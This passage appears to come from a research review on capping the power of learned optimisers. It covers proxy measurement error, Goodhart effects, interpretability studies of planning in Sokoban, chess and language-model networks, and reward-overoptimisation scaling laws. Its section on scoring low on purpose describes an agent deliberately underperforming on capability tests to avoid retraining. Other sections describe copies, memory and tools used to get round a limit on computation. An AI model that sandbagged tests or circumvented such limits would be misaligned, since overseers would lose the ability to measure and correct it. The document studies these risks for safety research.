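The designer sets the bound on a reading, and the reading may be wrong. Suppose serious harm becomes possible at 20 bits of real power, and each reading equals the real power plus a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The designer wants a model with 20 bits to have at most a 1% chance of passing. One per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.326 standard deviations below its mean, so the highest acceptable bound is

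$$b = 20 - 2.326\,\sigma.$$

This gives a bound of about 15.3 for a standard deviation of 2 and about 8.4 for a standard deviation of 5. If the standard deviation is above 8.6, no positive bound is acceptable. The difference between $b$ and 20 is latitude that a harmless model loses only because the designer can't measure precisely.

The calculation also assumes that nobody selected the model for its reading. Suppose developers build 100 models, each with 20 bits of real power and an independent error, and keep any that pass. The chance that at least one passes is 63%. To reduce that to 1%, the risk for each model must be about one in 10,000, which lowers the bound to 12.6 bits for a standard deviation of 2 and to 1.4 bits for a standard deviation of 5. A training process that selects on the reading tries far more than 100 settings of the parameters, but neighbouring settings probably have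 similar errors, so nobody knows how many independent attempts this amounts to.

The shape of a proxy's error distribution matters more as selection gets stronger. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors cause only a very weak Goodhart effect. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's distribution, a higher score goes with a worse result among the highest-scoring cases.

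When a proxy is used to bound power, the dangerous errors are large underestimates. Suppose the errors still have a standard deviation of 2 but follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal distribution but produces extreme values much more often. At a risk of 1%, the bound falls only from 15.3 to 14.8. At a risk of one in 10,000, the bound is 12.6 with normal errors, but no bound is low enough with the heavier-tailed ones. Checking the proxy on a few hundred ordinary models would reveal little about errors that rare.

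### Four Goodhart effects on a power proxy

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail under selection, and random error is only one of them. In its model, a regulator cannot observe the goal directly and so selects whatever does well on a metric. For a limit on power, the regulator is the designer or the training process, the metric is the reading $m$, and the goal is a model that is really as weak as its reading suggests.

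Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting on a measurement also selects for its error. Suppose the real power of candidate models averages 20 bits with a standard deviation of 5, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 5. Half the variance in the readings is then error, so a model measured at 10 bits has an expected power of 15. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this. The problem is fairly mild, because a lower reading still indicates a weaker model on average, and a designer who knows both distributions can treat a reading of 10 as 15. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, warns that such corrections are often intractable to calculate. They also require the designer's assumptions to match reality.

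In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Model size could fail this way as a proxy for power. Suppose a list of every turn in one long maze takes 1,000 bits to store and a general maze-solver takes 600. Training might find either under a cap of 2,000 bits, but only the solver fits under a cap of 800. The tighter cap would then produce the stronger search, even if smaller models had always been weaker before. The same failure can happen without a switch from one kind of algorithm to another, if a designer fits a straight line to data from ordinary models and the true relationship curves outside that range.

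Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody changes the metric in a way that doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length doesn't make answers more informative. Similarly, strong planners might write long plans, but training a model to write shorter plans may not reduce the planning behind them. In a cruder case, a teacher alters students' grades without changing anything else. A developer could similarly get around a size limit by splitting one model into two files and reporting the size of each.

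Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, which could be the learned optimiser or the company that trains it. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed the snakes. If regulators exempted every model below a certain reading, developers would have a reason to look for the most powerful design that still qualified. An agent can also exploit existing errors in the proxy. If a test of planning ability covers logistics but not negotiation, a learned optimiser that does its strongest planning in negotiations will pass.

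According to *Embedded Agency*, these effects tend to appear in roughly this order as optimisation power increases: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. This is an argument for limiting a learned optimiser, since a weak one might never reach the later kinds. But the limit doesn't weaken the training process, which can select on $m$ as strongly as before.

Weak optimisers can also suffer causal failures. In *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, a series of forum posts, David Manheim gives the example of trying to catch more water in a cup. Someone might move the cup next to a wall, where more water falls, and accidentally break the cup against it. This takes very little optimisation, so we can't expect a cap on power to prevent damage that a learned optimiser could do with one careless action.

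### Power can move to channels that nobody measures

A proxy usually covers only some of the ways a system can be powerful. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several valuable features, resources are limited, and the proxy counts only some of the features. In this model, maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources still supporting it could be used to raise the proxy instead.

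Neth's example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can be negative. The true value is $x + y$, and resources limit the features to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that counts only happiness ends up with 4.25 of it and no beauty.

A limit on power increases power in whatever channels it omits. Let $x$ now stand for power in a measured channel and $y$ for power in an unmeasured one, with the same limit on resources, and suppose training maximises their total. Without a cap, $x$ and $y$ are both 3.32. If the designer caps $x$ at 1, $y$ grows to 4.17. Measured power falls by 70%, but total power falls by only 22%, from 6.64 to 5.17.

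One such channel is the heuristics that training works out in advance. In the toy model with 50 varieties, a bound of 5 removes 20 bits of search, but training makes up 12 of them through extra tuning. This shift can be an improvement, and is the purpose of a time penalty, because training tunes the heuristics for the base objective. But good heuristics can also make a short search much more effective, whatever its objective.

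Memory lets a system get around a limit on steps per query. If it can run for 1,000 steps per query and save its notes, it can spread a 50,000-step search over 50 queries. Tools also let a system get around the limit. A model that calls a chess engine uses only a few steps to make the call, and the engine does the search.

An agent can do even more with copies of itself. *Embedded Agency* points out that they can give it enough computing power to attempt a brute-force search. Suppose 1,024 copies each pick the best of 1,024 random plans, and one more copy picks the best of their choices. Each copy selects one option out of 1,024, which is 10 bits, but together they select the best of about a million plans. That is 20 bits, the danger point in the calibration example.

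A limited system might also write a program that has no limit. *Embedded Agency* raises this problem for quantilisers, which have no special reason to keep quantilising when they improve themselves or build other agents.

Counting every channel, the obvious remedy, makes the measurement noisier. If a designer adds readings from five channels, each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 2, the total's error has a standard deviation of about 4.5. The acceptable bound at a risk of 1% then falls from 15.3 to 9.6. The total also omits any channel the designer hasn't thought of.

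### When weakness looks like alignment

Hubinger and colleagues use the term suboptimality alignment when, for example, a learned optimiser seems aligned only because it can't find a more complicated strategy. Another of their examples is a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. The robot cleans the room very well because it wrongly believes that this destroys the dirt. If it finds out where the dirt really goes, it will stop cleaning.

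In this case the objective is wrong, unlike that of a well-aligned robot that makes mistakes, and training has selected the mistake because it leads to good behaviour. A limit on power can have the same effect.

Suppose a learned optimiser considers plans in order from simple to complicated and chooses the one that scores highest on its mesa-objective. One of the first 100 plans is helpful and outscores every other plan until number 5,000, which is harmful and scores higher. If the bound allows 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 plans, the system chooses the helpful one, so a developer who raises the bound in those steps sees nothing wrong. When the bound reaches 5,000, the system switches to the harmful plan.

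A search that samples plans at random gives more warning. If one plan in 5,000 is harmful, the chance of drawing at least one harmful plan is 18% with 1,000 samples and 63% with 5,000. Tests could detect the problem early, but the original bound was already unsafe.

Developers will be tempted to raise the bound. In the toy model with 50 varieties, raising it from 5 bits to 10 recovers 3.5 of the 8 lost bits. *Embedded Agency* warns of the same temptation with a quantiliser's risk setting.

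Harm can also build up gradually. In Neth's example, suppose happiness and beauty both start at 3, for a total of 6, and an optimiser that counts only happiness uses up the spare resources first. The total rises to 6.58 as happiness reaches 3.58. Any further happiness comes at the expense of beauty, so the total falls back to 6 when happiness reaches 4 and eventually to 4.25. A bound that stopped the optimiser when happiness was near 3.58 would leave the total higher than it started, even though the objective is wrong.

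Finding that point is difficult. Neth considers running a system until things start to get worse and then switching it off. This requires people to notice the decline, even though the effects may be delayed and much of what matters may be hard to measure. They also have to work out whether the system caused it, and the system has to let them switch it off.

Keeping the bound fixed doesn't guarantee that suboptimality alignment will last. Learning a single fact, such as that landfill sites exist, may change the cleaning robot's behaviour without changing its measured computation. Any bound on computation has this weakness, because new information can improve a system's plans just as more searching can.

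Lowering the bound isn't always safer either. *Embedded Agency* describes a system that is safe if it learns human values very precisely but becomes more misaligned as its approximation gets worse. Manheim adds that a learned optimiser weaker than its base optimiser may rely on a simpler model of the world. It might assume something is constant when its own actions can change it, and so cause a failure that the base optimiser's model would have predicted.

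### Scoring low on purpose

So far, the learned optimiser has had no influence over its own reading, but it might gain some if it understood what the reading was for. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the incentive to do so with an agent on a small grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, and the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible over five episodes. Training can change the agent after either of the first two episodes but not later. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training corrects it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes and then switches to B, it reaches B three times.

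Suppose the first two episodes are tests of planning ability, and developers retrain any model that scores above the bound. If an agent's objective depends on keeping its planning ability for later, its best strategy is to plan badly in both tests. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for such deception. The agent's objective has to extend beyond the next change to its parameters, it has to model the fact that it is being selected and roughly what for, and it has to predict that the threat of modification will end. Deliberately scoring low also requires enough control to fail convincingly. Some frontier models can recognise tests, which makes the second condition more plausible but doesn't show that they meet the others.

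Low scores can arise without any such plan. If developers keep retraining until a model passes, they select for models that do badly on the test and well on everything else. They can reduce this effect by keeping the test out of training and limiting the number of attempts.

Proxies based on behaviour are much easier to fake than those based on architecture, because a network can't reduce its number of parameters or layers by performing badly. But those counts are a poor measure of what the network can do, so a designer has to choose between a proxy that is hard to fake and one that tracks the network's real power more closely.

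More testing doesn't fully solve the problem. *Embedded Agency* considers programs that are supposed to output 1 forever, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs output 1 for a very long time before they output a 0. The longest such delay among programs of length $L$ grows faster than any computable function of $L$, so testers can't wait long enough to rule out a failure. Restricting the programs to fast ones doesn't help, because a slightly longer program can output 1 for much longer before it fails. This worst-case argument is about how much testers can learn from watching a program, so a cap on what the program can do at each step could still limit the damage.

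Later in his series, Manheim doubts that the base optimiser can keep control of the learned optimiser it produces. To choose a learned optimiser well, the base optimiser would need a model that includes the learned optimiser's behaviour, so it would have to stay the larger of the two, which he thinks is unlikely to be guaranteed in general. Hubinger and colleagues worry similarly that inspecting a network's internals might require the base optimiser to be better at finding problems than the learned optimiser is at hiding them. Training such a base optimiser might require a third optimiser, which would have the same problem overseeing the base optimiser.

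A reliable bound on the learned optimiser's size or computation would help keep it smaller than the optimiser that trains it. But ordinary gradient descent only follows the slope of the loss and doesn't model the network's behaviour, so in practice the people and models that run the tests must detect hidden ability. To do that, they would have to remain more capable than the system they are testing.

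### Whether a limited system can compete

Even a limit that works may not last if unlimited systems are more useful. In the LessWrong post *Do mesa-optimization problems correlate with low-slack?*, sudo (2022) asked whether changing the slack in training (how far it stops short of optimising as hard as possible) could balance inner and outer alignment risks. A user, aog, replied that optimising very hard is what makes AI capable of interesting things, and that handicapping a system sacrifices too much to be a solution. The reply was about training in general, but it applies equally to a cap on learned search.

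The handicap could be large. In the toy model, with 50 varieties of environment and a bound of 5, a rival without the bound has 8 more bits for each variety, so it can select 256 times as finely. If customers move to the rival, the limit will apply only to systems that few people use.

A limit may still suit narrow tasks. With 10 varieties, the same bound doesn't reduce performance. Hubinger and colleagues think their collection of specialised services might remain competitive with a general system. This works only if the services don't together become a powerful search, as the thousand copies did, so the collection might need its own limit.

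Another reply is that a limit can give researchers time to find a better safeguard. Barnett intended his restriction on power only as a short-term patch. A temporary handicap is easier to accept than a permanent one, but the time is useful only if researchers use it for that purpose. If all developers observed the limit, it would not put any of them at a competitive disadvantage. Outsiders would need to be able to check the proxy, however, which favours simple counts of parameters or operations.

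The loss from a limit also depends on how well developers can measure power. Suppose again that there are 50 varieties and that danger starts at 20 bits of search. With perfect measurement, developers can set the bound at 20 bits and lose only half a bit. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 bits, the bound drops to 8.4 bits and the loss rises to 5.5. On these figures, most of the competitive handicap comes from measurement error, and a better proxy would remove that part without making the system more dangerous.

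## Experiments that look for search inside trained networks

The most direct proxy for a learned optimiser's power would be a measure of its search, such as how many plans it compares or how far ahead they go. To measure this, researchers first have to find the search in the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. They have made the most progress with networks that play puzzles and board games, where they know what a plan should look like.

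### A network that behaves like a planner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, which means trial and error without a built-in model of how moves change the board. Their network, a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), has no built-in search procedure either. The version later researchers mostly studied has three layers and a memory laid out like the grid. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, for nine layers of serial computation, and keeps its memory from one move to the next.

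This network solved 99% of ordinary levels that were not in its training set. After training on levels with four boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, and one of their criteria was that a planner should do better with more time. To test this, they blocked the agent's moves for up to 10 steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing. This raised performance by about 5% on a harder set of levels, but a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

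On the hardest levels, a deeper variant of the network solved 80% in less than 48 minutes, while a conventional tree search guided by a small network solved 94% in 10 hours. Learned search would produce all of these results, but good enough heuristics might too, so later researchers looked inside the network.

### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a DRC agent with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one particular fact from a network's activations. For every square on the board, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes that received only the activations for that square did far better than probes that received the board itself. The network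 had therefore already computed most of this information.

Together, the readings for all the squares form a map of the agent's future route. In the published examples, routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the network sometimes replaces a route that turns out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, giving the network 15 extra runs through its layers, the maps predicted what the agent later did more accurately.

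A map could predict the agent's moves without causing them, so they also tried to change it. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then edited the activations so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and "planned" at the first turn of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using untrained probes.

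| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Same, untrained probe | Agent pushes box along long route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits clearly work, though the untrained probes also succeeded about 30% of the time in most conditions, and their results varied widely. The levels were simple and designed by hand.

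Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a tougher test on standard hard levels, with a DRC network of only 1.29 million parameters. Their box probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. To change a plan, they made the smallest edit that would bring the probe's reading up to a chosen value $\alpha$. If $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ the list of weights that the probe gives them, the edited activations are

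$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot p).$$

For instance, if the reading $h \cdot p$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 30, the edit raises the reading by exactly 20. Edits with the box probe changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. In some of the failures, the intended push would have trapped a box. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, the figure rose to 82.5%.

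The probe for the agent's own movements was much less effective than the box probe for changing the agent's behaviour. It predicted those movements fairly well, scoring 72 out of 100 against the box probe's 86, but edits based on it changed the agent's action only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% with three directions to choose from. Being able to read a plan from a network is therefore weak evidence that the network acts on it.

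### Wasted moves that buy computation

Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed that the network benefits from extra time. Six idle steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%, but the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 idle steps. The benefit was greater on levels with longer solutions. On levels the agent could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them, which could block the rest of the level.

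The agent also got extra time without the experimenters' help. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward by 0.1 points. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, and the plan improved faster during them than during other steps. Giving the agent six idle steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the agent then followed the same route for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They conclude that most of the circles exist because training rewarded the extra computation.

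This is a small example of a system getting around a limit on computation. The architecture permits nine layers per move, with no built-in way to get more. During training, the agent learned to get more by making harmless moves, since it keeps its memory from one move to the next. Six extra steps add 54 layers of serial computation. A limit on the whole episode would be harder to get around. In these tests, each standard level ended after 120 steps, which capped the total at 1,080 layers.

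### How the network builds its plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, traces how the plan forms. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. The group inspected all 96 and found the plan in 59. In a channel for pushes to the right, for example, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will go right.

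The network starts short stretches of route next to the boxes and targets. Learned filters then extend each stretch one square at a time, straight on or around a corner. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along the route, erasing it so that another can form. If two routes leave a square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first and one became dominant within two steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

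To test this account, they erased the channels' memory from one step to the next. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. They found the same kinds of mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately. However, they could not identify a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels.

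It is less clear whether this counts as search. The 2024 paper defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. The researchers found no record of a plan's value, and no correlation between the thinking time a level needed and the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. The later findings weaken that conclusion, since they show partial routes competing. But the competition happens square by square, which may be why nobody could find a single value for each plan.

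The 2025 paper goes further and claims that this network settles whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. It treats the path activations as something like a learned value function, because they carry information about good and bad prospects along a route. This value function differs from the training reward, which penalised every step, because the activations do not fall as a route gets longer. The network prefers short routes only because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

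There is strong evidence that the network forms plans and chooses between them, but weaker evidence that it explicitly represents an objective, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser also requires. Part of the network's objective exists only in how quickly its planned routes grow, so someone looking for a stored goal would miss that part.

The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when the researchers multiplied the strength of its route-extending filters by 1.4. It still had the same number of parameters and used the same number of layers per move, so a designer using either number as a proxy would have recorded no change, even though the network could now sustain much longer plans.

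### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a larger network, built to win games rather than to be studied. It came from Leela Chess Zero, which combines a network with a tree search. Jenner and colleagues removed the tree search and kept the network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that chooses a move in one forward pass. Without the search, it still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It had learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's tree searches, so it is an amortised optimiser in the sense of the Conjecture post. Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether it had also learned to look ahead by itself.

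They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker version of it does not. Each has one winning move, followed by a known best reply and a known third move by the first player. For each puzzle they made an altered position in which Leela prefers a different move. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered position into Leela's run on the original, and measured the drop in the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is Leela's probability for that move.

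Copying the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88 in the tenth layer, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, excluding the square that differed between the positions and the squares where the first and third moves land. A probe could also predict the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

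Information about the third move also travels back to the decision about the first. Transformers pass information between positions through attention weights, of which Leela has about 1.5 million. Setting the single weight that links the two moves' landing squares to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

These figures apply to positions the researchers chose because look-ahead was likely there. In 83% of the puzzles the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, and the effects are weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. Cruz (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025) reports evidence that Leela considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies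 greatly with the position.

Even where look-ahead exists, it may not decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to test whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally and is then overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override the look-ahead. Such a network could play worse than its internal search would allow, and further training that removed the override might improve its play without adding any search.

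### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

A different line of work looks for an optimiser in how transformers learn from examples in their input. Suppose the input contains $N$ solved examples, each with a number or list of numbers $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, followed by a new case $x$. One way to answer is to fit a linear model by gradient descent. If the model starts with weights of zero and takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the mean squared error, its prediction is

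$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \, (x_i \cdot x).$$

A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this sum. It compares the new case with each example, weights each example's answer by how well the two match, and adds up the results. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new case of 3 and $\eta = 0.4$, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct for the rule $y = 2x$.

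In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on regression problems of this kind. Some learned weights that implement the gradient step. Others produced linear models that closely matched the results of gradient descent, even on data unlike their training data. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues then hypothesised that transformers in general perform so well because their architecture favours mesa-optimisation within the forward pass.

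The evidence for language models is thin. The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* objects that the 2023 paper seems to promise an explanation of models like GPT but studies small, usually single-layer models on toy tasks. Under another post, *Transformers learn in context by gradient descent*, the paper's first author agreed that the mechanistic account covers only attention-only transformers, and said he had tried to limit the claim to the simple problems in the paper.

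Forum readers also disputed whether such a network is a learned optimiser at all. One view was that it is, because it runs an optimisation algorithm on a particular objective, squared error. A critic replied that the network doesn't explicitly represent that objective. It computes one fixed function that happens to be the gradient step for squared error, and nobody could redirect it to a different measure of error. Without some such requirement, any program would count as optimising something. Another reader asked how much flexibility would be enough, for example whether a network that could switch between three measures of error on request would qualify, but nobody offered a clear cut-off.

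A third group was more concerned with the danger than the definition. They argued that these networks optimise how well a model fits the examples, not what happens in the world, and that most functions are safe to optimise. They accepted that the result answers one argument against learned optimisers, that an optimisation algorithm is too inefficient a structure for training to produce, but they saw no reason in it to think that training would produce one that pursues consequences.

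In this setting a designer could at least count gradient steps, because each layer has room for only a limited number. But the count is a poor measure of what the steps achieve. In the example above, one step finds the exact answer because $\eta$ has the right value. With $\eta = 0.04$, it would predict 0.6. Training sets $\eta$, so a network can get more from each step without taking more steps.

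### Planning in language models

Language models are harder to examine because nobody can list in advance what their plans might contain. *ParaScopes* (2025) proposes a test that does not depend on whether a model "plans" in a human sense. Under this test, a model plans at some scale, such as a paragraph, if researchers can decode information about the content at that scale from its activations before it writes that content. In small models, including one with three billion parameters, the paper's decoding methods recovered information equivalent to at least five tokens of future text.

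In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied models on artificial grammars, path-finding tasks and ordinary text, without letting them write out their reasoning. They found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. The models also kept information about correct continuations they did not use, as a search over alternatives would require. Predictions relied mostly on recent computation, although earlier computation contributed too.

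Decoding alone proves little, as the probe for the Sokoban agent's own movements showed. A language model may also encode the next few words simply because they usually follow. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore separates information that a probe can detect from what it calls causally active planning sites, which researchers identify by patching activations, as Jenner and colleagues did. It cites earlier evidence of such a site in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the planning information moves to the newline token at the end of a line. According to the 2025 Sokoban paper, explanations of Haiku hold only for the prompts that researchers tested, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

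### From evidence of search to a number

Researchers can also measure the results of search instead of looking for the search itself. In 2024, Bostock did this with small transformers, using empirical measures of how much a trained policy optimises the world and how much impact it has. Optimisation mostly rose with the reward a model earned, and impact was typically greater than that reward required. These measures may not correspond to anything in the network's algorithm, so they can't show whether it searches.

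KL divergence is one way to see how impact can exceed what a task requires. Suppose the default policy succeeds 10% of the time and the trained one 90%. The smallest possible divergence between their outcomes is about 2.5 bits. If there are eight equally likely ways to succeed and the trained policy always uses the same one, the divergence rises to 5.2 bits, though the success rate is no higher. A limit of 4 bits would rule out this policy but allow an equally successful one that varied its method.

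None of these methods yet gives a number that could serve as $m$ in the constrained training problem. Their results are in different units, such as 50 steps of Sokoban, seven chess moves or five tokens, and nobody knows how to convert one into another or into a risk of harm. Like the goal-directedness score for an unknown goal, they also tend to give only lower bounds, because a probe finds only what researchers train it to find. The most complete account, of the Sokoban network, took years and still left a fifth of the channels unexplained, even though the network has only about a million parameters.

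The benefit from extra thinking time comes closest to a usable measure. Researchers can measure it without examining the network's internals, and in the agent that Bush and colleagues studied, it emerged during training along with the plans that probes could read. But it measures how much more a network could do with additional computation, not how much it already does. A network that already gives itself extra time, as the Sokoban agent did by walking in circles, would probably gain less from idle steps and so look like a weaker planner than it is.

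Using any of these readings in training would also risk a Goodhart effect, since a network could pass by storing its plans somewhere the probes don't cover. For now, the methods are more useful for checking other limits. In the Sokoban network, for example, they showed that a plan can reach 50 steps ahead despite a limit of nine layers per move, because memory carries the plan from one move to the next.

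## Experiments that impose a limit and record the result

Researchers have capped or penalised several of these proxies and recorded both what the system achieved and what went wrong. Most of the experiments limit a whole policy rather than an identified search inside it. They also usually start from a flawed reward, whereas a learned optimiser may have a flawed objective of its own. In the LessWrong thread that sudo started, aog wrote that mesa-optimisation doesn't cause the best-known result, which has more to do with how models generalise under optimisation pressure. The experiments show how a limit changes behaviour when a system optimises the wrong thing, but a designer would need to know more than that about a learned optimiser.

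### How true reward changes with divergence

The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. If they optimise too hard against it, the answers get worse. Measuring this with people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

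One of their two methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original model has an exact formula. An answer that beats a fraction $u$ of all answers becomes $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely, so if no two answers tie,

$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 16$ this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (2.6 bits). The top answer becomes 16 times as likely, which is 4 bits, but the average over all answers is lower.

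The other method was reinforcement learning. Under both, the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, and with the original model's average gold score set to 0, the fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy reward model. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$. The gold score then peaks at 1 when the divergence is 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers, and falls back to 0 at 16 nats. Choosing from 16 answers already achieves 90% of the peak. Stopping at half the ideal divergence loses 9% of the gain and going to twice the ideal loses 17%, so a designer who is unsure where the peak is should set the bound low.

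Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The curves describe averages, and results for single questions are much less orderly. When the model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was a sponge. Out of 100 or 1,000 it was a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower gold score. Out of 30,000 it was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

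Larger proxy reward models could withstand more optimisation. Under reinforcement learning they had a smaller $\beta$ and the same $\alpha$, so the gold score peaked higher and at a greater divergence. A bound on divergence therefore has to suit the particular reward model. It also has to suit the optimisation method, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. A policy can diverge a lot through changes that don't affect its reward, or change its behaviour substantially through a small, targeted divergence.

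They also tried a penalty on KL divergence. It didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, and it acted much like stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. That is still useful to someone who wants a bound, since a bound is meant to stop optimisation early, but the penalty didn't guide the policy towards better ways of using the same divergence.

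### Later versions of the curve

The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models with a tighter limit on divergence, relied more on simple features such as length. A tight limit can therefore make a policy rely on the crudest parts of its proxy, much as the teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment ended up staying silent.

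*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of training data. If $M$ is the number of human or simulated comparisons and $K$ the divergence budget, performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The paper derives this as an upper bound that a suitable procedure can reach. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies based on models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Raising the budget $K$ beyond roughly $\log M$ brings no further benefit, so doubling the divergence that a policy can use well requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. Where good feedback is scarce, a fairly tight bound may therefore sacrifice no performance, because the policy could not have benefited from a looser one.

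### Rare errors with enormous scores

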